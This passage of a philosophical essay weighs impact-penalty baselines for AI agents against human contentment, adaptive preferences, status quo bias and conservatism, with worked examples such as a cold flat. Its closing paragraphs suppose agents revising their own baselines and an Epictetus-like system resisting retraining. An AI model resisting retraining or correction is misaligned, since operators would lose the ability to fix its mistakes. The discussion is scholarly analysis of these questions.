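Carroll and colleagues' rule takes Bob's life without the assistant as the standard, however good or bad that life is. Other baselines also ignore the quality of the starting point, so an agent will measure from an unheated flat just as it would from a well-run kitchen. Contentment is open to a similar complaint, because a contented person values her lot whatever it is. There are several arguments for favouring what one already has, but those that support contentment may not support using a baseline.

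### Students and their stereos

One argument is that people who value what they have are happier. Jeff Larsen and Amie McKibban, the psychologists who tested Rabbi Schachtel's maxim in *Is Happiness Having What You Want, Wanting What You Have, or Both?*, found some support for this in two studies, which asked undergraduates about belongings such as cars, stereos and beds. Bownds (2008), in *Happiness is*, a short summary of the research, gives the correlations with happiness:

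| Measure | Correlation with happiness |
|---|---|
| Having what one wants | 0.41 |
| Wanting what one has | 0.36 |
| Owning more things | 0.25 |
| Wanting things in general | 0.11 (counted as no correlation) |

Wanting what one has shares about 13 per cent of its variation with happiness, and having what one wants shares about 17 per cent, based on the squared correlations. Wanting what one has also accounted for part of the link between happiness and gratitude. Larsen and McKibban's result held up in a replication published in 2015.

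The students may have been happy for other reasons and liked their belongings more as a result. They were also American undergraduates thinking about consumer goods, so the figures are weak evidence about people who own almost nothing.

Fink (2013), in *Better to Be a Renunciant*, draws on Buddhism to argue, more radically, that people would be better off without cravings, because satisfying one only fills a gap, much as recovering from an illness only restores health. The finding that students who wanted more things were no less happy is only weak evidence against this view, because their wants included things they already owned, and Fink distinguishes craving what one lacks from clinging to what one has.

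Even if valuing one's lot makes people happier, that doesn't help a designer choose a baseline. A household robot gets a better score by staying close to its baseline, but this makes the people in the house happier only if the house was worth keeping as it was.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Critics of adaptive preferences think people do something similar when they scale down their wants to match what they can get. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) describes two main criticisms. Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum objected that these preferences lead people away from things that are objectively good and hold back progress in developing countries.

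A girl whose village keeps her out of school may come to say that she never wanted to read. If an official asks the villagers whether they are satisfied, she will say yes, and he may decide that the village doesn't need a school. An AI assistant that persuades its user to lower their standards creates the same kind of satisfaction on purpose.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* finds that in some of these cases people make an error of reasoning by changing what their reasons mean. A man might call long hours "challenging" while he hopes for a promotion and "exhausting" once someone else gets it. He still seems to be judging the job by its hours, but he now describes them with a word that means something different.

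Still, it would be odd to condemn every preference that people form this way. A boy who finds out that he can't sing may take up carpentry and come to love it. He can be glad of how that happened, whereas the fox would have to avoid examining how its preference formed. A person's own appraisal therefore separates some good adaptations from bad ones. It works less well for the girl, because if everyone she knows thinks reading is unsuitable for girls, she may approve of her preference too. Requiring her to know exactly what she is missing would be too strict, since hardly anyone knows that about the lives they didn't lead.

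Breakey accepts that adaptive preferences are the person's own and count for something, but is cautious about letting them play certain roles in politics. This seems right, because the girl's contentment is a good reason for her to enjoy her life but a poor reason for the official to withhold a school. The designer of a baseline is always closer to the official's position, because the designer accepts a situation on behalf of the people who have to live in it.

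A Stoic could reply that acceptance concerns only what one cannot change. The girl can be at peace with the years she missed and still enrol tomorrow. This answers much of Sen and Nussbaum's objection if people judge correctly what they can change. Deprived people may not, especially when they could get a school built together but not alone. Epictetus also counted property and reputation among things outside a person's control, though most people can do something about both.

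The Stoic reply doesn't help the designer either, because a baseline penalty applies to changes the agent *can* make, and those are the changes Epictetus would hold it responsible for.

### Why here and not a little to either side?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have, even when chance gave it to them. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite an experiment in which researchers handed some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap them. About 90 per cent kept what they had. In another study, electricity customers in California chose among six combinations of price and reliability:

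| Customers' current service | Chose to keep it | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Less reliable, at a lower price | 58.3% | 5.8% |

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They admit that this bias is hard to prove. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be irrational, but fondness is less likely to explain why people prefer their current rate of power cuts.

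Their reversal test is a way to detect the bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity, such as human intelligence, should consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, they are committed to thinking that the present level is better than those just above and below it. Few levels have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did, and the person should explain why they think it does.

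An agent with a distance penalty fails this test by design. If its baseline is a flat at 14 degrees, it scores 13 and 15 equally, both below 14. If someone had switched it on when the flat was at 9 degrees, it would have scored 9 highest. A contented woman can pass the test because she can value her inland house and still say that a damper house would be worse and one by the sea would be better.

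Bostrom and Ord also consider ways a defender of the status quo might meet the challenge, such as showing that some process has already tuned the quantity. For example, evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. The corresponding claim about a baseline is that people have already tuned their surroundings.

Another reason to accept the starting point is the cost of change. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching might cost more than it is worth. People also build habits around the way things are, so this argument applies to changes made by AI too. It fits a stepwise inaction baseline better than a starting-state baseline, because the cost of a switch arises once while the benefit lasts. A stepwise inaction penalty also applies once to each change, but a starting-state penalty applies at every step for as long as the change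 lasts.

A third defence appeals to risk. Suppose an agent in lot B, worth 6, doesn't know whether A or C is better and is equally likely to end up in either if it leaves. If A is worth 10 and C is worth 2, the average is also 6, so ignorance alone gives the agent no reason to stay. If C were worth −20, the average would be −5 and it should stay. Bostrom and Ord make the same point about expected gains and losses in general. For AI, the argument from risk therefore depends on the harm from a bad change being larger than the benefit from a good one. That is plausible in a room full of fragile things, but less so where things are already going badly.

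### The poison in the water

Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test involves two different ideas of the status quo. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should obviously take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone who had the therapy will become cleverer than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to put the chemical back to keep intelligence where it is. But if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why it would have been bad to raise it by therapy when there was no chemical in the water.

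In the first half of the story, keeping the status quo means keeping the present level of intelligence. In the second half, it means letting events take their course. These correspond closely to the starting-state and inaction baselines. Suppose intelligence starts at 100, the poison takes away 5 points and the therapy adds 5. An agent with no task receives a penalty for each point of difference from its baseline:

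| | The poison arrives | The poison clears, after doctors have given the therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | Gives the therapy, to stay at 100 | Puts poison back, to stay at 100 |
| Inaction or stepwise inaction baseline | Withholds the therapy and accepts 95 | Lets intelligence rise to 105 |
| Bostrom and Ord's judgement | Give the therapy | Let intelligence rise |

Each kind of baseline leads to one right action and one wrong action. A starting-state agent that lost points only for reductions in intelligence would act correctly in both cases, but only because its designer had told it that more intelligence is better.

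The reversal test can't show that change is always good. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and would require altering clothes, buildings and vehicles. A defender of present heights can cite both points as reasons to keep them, but the distance penalty includes no reason for choosing 14 degrees.

### David and the better Eve

Another possible reply to the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord do not discuss, comes from G. A. Cohen (2011). *Rescuing conservatism* defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a political philosopher known for his egalitarianism, and he was not defending existing privilege. McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* describes the attitude as an appreciative stance towards the given world, and argues that one can take it without being politically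 conservative.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's conservative bias with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the statue were made of a unique material, and Michelangelo could break it up to make an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should not. Somebody who would destroy *David* for a slightly better statue cares about beauty in general but fails to value this particular beautiful thing. People can also have a personal reason to keep something, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress because it is hers, though she could buy a finer one. Cohen allows that a large enough improvement can outweigh the bias, but thinks one should still regret what is lost.

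Pugh and colleagues then change the example so that Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* and announces that he could use the material for something even better. Destroying an hour-old statue seems much easier to accept, which suggests that much of the reluctance about *David* comes from its history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who want to maximize value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. A starting-state baseline doesn't account for history, so it protects a coffee cup that somebody put down a minute before the robot came on as firmly as an arrangement that the family has kept for forty years.

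Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on attachment. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and losing those things hurts. Quigley suggests that one could model the bias as a multiplier, so that a familiar thing counts for, say, 1.2 times its value. Applied to the three lots, this gives quite different results from a distance penalty:

| Present lot | Value | Value with a multiplier of 1.2 | Extra protection | Smallest offer that would justify moving |
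|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 2 | above 12 |
| B | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 | above 7.2 |
| C | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | above 2.4 |

Someone in B would turn down a lot worth 7 but move to A, and someone in C would leave for almost anything better, so better lots get stronger protection. A distance penalty, by contrast, subtracts 4 points for a move between B and C in either direction, so it protects the bad lot as much as the better one. With a multiplier of 3, which Quigley calls extreme and indefensible, someone in B would refuse A.

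People also get attached to bad things, such as unjust laws. Quigley thinks losing them can still be a real harm to those people, but that the attachment is unjustified. So Cohen's argument supports keeping the vase whole, and perhaps leaving the old furniture where it is, but not a penalty for removing mould.

Quigley adds that attachment should fade. If someone destroyed a beloved college and built an equally good one, there would at first be a case for restoring the old one, but it would weaken as people grew attached to the new one. A starting-state agent would keep trying to restore the old college indefinitely.

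Quigley argues that people have reason to keep this bias, even if they could train themselves out of it, because it helps them to be content. A person who is always ready to swap her house, her work or her husband for a slightly better version will probably be miserable, even if most of the swaps succeed. She needs to take some of her life as given. But the benefit comes largely from not making the comparison. She would get little peace from checking every morning whether another husband would be better, even if she always decided to stay. An agent with a baseline-relative objective has to make such a comparison at every step, so in this respect it is more like the restless person than the contented one.

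### What a room shows about its owner

The best argument for a baseline is that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, think this explains why inaction is an appealing baseline, since acting is more likely than doing nothing to spoil a state that is already good. But their robot infers what people must have wanted for the world to look the way it does, rather than protecting the present state for its own sake.

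Suppose a robot arrives in a room where a woman called Alice has been living, and finds a vase standing in the middle of the floor. For each guess θ about what Alice wants, the robot calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in this state, *s*₀:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

It adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have reached the observed state, then looks for the θ that makes that state most likely. For example, suppose Alice would have an even chance of knocking the vase over each day if she didn't care about it, and would always walk round it if she did. After five days, the chance of the vase being whole is 1/32 if she doesn't care and 1 if she does. If the robot thought both equally likely at the start and then finds the vase whole, it should be 32/33, or about 97 per cent, sure that she cares.

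Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small grid worlds. The first agent followed only its assigned task. The second also lost points for departing from the features of the starting state, and the third used relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| | Task only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase | fail | pass | pass | pass |
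| Leave a moving toy train alone | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Pick apples, with no instruction to do so | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Put a battery in the train, when the task includes it | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
| Put a battery in the train, when the task leaves it out | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Walk round a vase that Alice never went near | fail | pass | pass | fail |

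The agent with the starting-state penalty broke the train to stop it from moving, which is the same fault that left the diner without her sushi. The robot that inferred preferences saw apples in a basket and went to pick more. It also saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, concluded that Alice wanted it to keep running, and supplied the other battery. It failed only in the last world, because Alice's route gave her no chance to break the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and so avoided it.

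This improves on protecting everything, but Shah and colleagues had to list the relevant features by hand and give the robot exact knowledge of how each world worked. AIhub describes a later version that learns without a reward function. For example, it learned to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg from a single state in which the cheetah was already balancing.

The method also treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plans. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may conclude from her packed boxes that she likes living among them. A robot that follows only the preferences it has inferred also usually has little reason to change anything. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, and proposes combining the inferred preferences with other information about what people want.

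### A cold flat

Both this assumption and Krakovna's account of baselines are easy to accept when the default is a tidy room with a vase, but less so when the default is bad. Suppose a cleaning robot arrives in a rented flat that is at 14 degrees because a heating valve has been stuck for five days. Only the landlord has had the key to the valve cupboard. The tenant is cold but has stopped complaining. The robot can reach the valve and turn it.

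Shah and colleagues' inference works properly if the robot knows that the tenant couldn't reach the valve. The flat would be cold whether or not she minded, so the temperature isn't evidence either way. But the robot might wrongly believe that she could have turned the valve and, if she minded the cold, would have had an even chance of doing so each day. The chance of finding it still stuck after five days would then be 1/32 if she minds and 1 if she doesn't. If the robot starts from even odds, the same calculation that protected the vase makes it 97 per cent sure that she doesn't mind the cold, even though she had no power to change it.

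The official makes this mistake about the girl in the village. To avoid it, the robot has to know what people could have changed, as well as what they left alone. Shah and colleagues mention a similar limit. People want oxygen in the air, but it is there regardless of what they do, so the robot wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues also model only one person. Where several people share a place, its state may mainly reflect the wishes of whoever controlled it.

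Krakovna's position is that a baseline marks only what happens by default. The flat would be just as cold if nobody had sent the robot, so the cold is not part of the robot's impact. This is a good answer to the charge of status quo bias, since it doesn't imply that 14 degrees is better than 20. It also sensibly lets the task reward cover improvements while the penalty covers accidents.

The penalty still applies to turning the valve. At 1 point a degree, the robot loses at least 6 points for warming the flat to 20 degrees, and its task of cleaning the floor earns it no points for warmth. If the baseline is only a description, the designer can only justify penalising a good departure from it by saying that most departures are bad, or that the robot can't tell which ones are good. The first answer brings back the assumption that people have already arranged things well, which is false in this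 flat. The second, the argument from risk, is more convincing, because the landlord may have shut the valve to stop a leak. But it justifies asking the tenant or the landlord before turning the valve, not leaving the tenant in the cold when they say yes. As with a moving car, doing nothing may also be dangerous, for instance if the temperature is still falling.

A Stoic tenant could be content in a home at 14 degrees and still call the landlord to get the heating fixed. Unlike the robot's penalty, her contentment wouldn't count against the repair.

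### If the agent could choose its baseline

So far the designer has chosen the baseline, but a more capable agent might be able to change it by revising its own goals. Suppose a starting-state agent began in B, a flood has carried it to C, and it is deciding whether to make C its baseline for the next ten days. Measured from B, ten days in C carry a penalty of 40 points and ten days in B carry none. Measured from C, the penalties are reversed. An agent that judges the change by its present objective will therefore keep B as its baseline and go back there, even though it has no reason to think that B is the best lot.

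An agent that looked for such a reason would find only that someone switched it on in B. Had they done so a day earlier or later, the baseline might have been different. The agent would do better to ask why its designers wanted a baseline. If they wanted one because people had arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, the agent can respect people's arrangements directly, whenever they were made. When the tenant moves her sofa, the agent would then accept the new position, even though it would score higher against the starting-state baseline with the sofa in its old one.

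The inaction baseline has the same weakness, because it also begins when someone switches the agent on. Stepwise inaction has no fixed starting date, so it might hold up better, but its distinction between the agent's last action and all its earlier ones is also hard to defend.

Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its AI model Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does want Claude to follow. It hopes that Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to construct any such rule itself. An agent that understands people could work out the rule "don't rearrange people's homes without asking", but could hardly work out "keep everything as it was at nine o'clock on the day you came on".

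Contentment isn't tied to a particular date and doesn't favour any particular lot, so reflection can't show it to be arbitrary in this way. People can also be content without believing that their lot is the best. But a starting-state agent that came to see A as better would have to give up either that judgement or its baseline. Contentment should therefore be more stable than the agent's baseline when challenged by argument.

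Contentment may be less stable when someone tampers with it. Suppose a person offers a contented woman a drug that would make her spend the rest of her life craving a house by the sea. If she values whatever situation she is in, including her own state of mind, she has no obvious ground for refusing. Quigley considers whether people should value their own conservatism enough to conserve it, and rejects the idea as "a bridge too far". He thinks conservatism needs reasons from outside itself, and that people might in principle find grounds for giving it up. The same seems true of contentment. The woman can refuse the drug because it would make her miserable, but then she is preferring one state of mind to another, and contentment alone gives her no reason to do that.

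Fink accepts something close to this. On the Buddhist view he describes, a person clings to nothing, not even to life or a self. She can still act, as someone can walk towards a destination without being attached to reaching it. Such a person would be very hard to threaten. An AI system like her would not resist being retrained by its operators, which is welcome, but the drawback is that it would not resist a thief retraining it either.

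Epictetus would give up his property, his reputation and his life, but not his own judgement and conduct. A system modelled on him would accept being moved or switched off but would still refuse to help a thief. But retraining changes a system's judgement, so a system that guarded its judgement as firmly as he did would resist retraining even when its operators had found a mistake in it.
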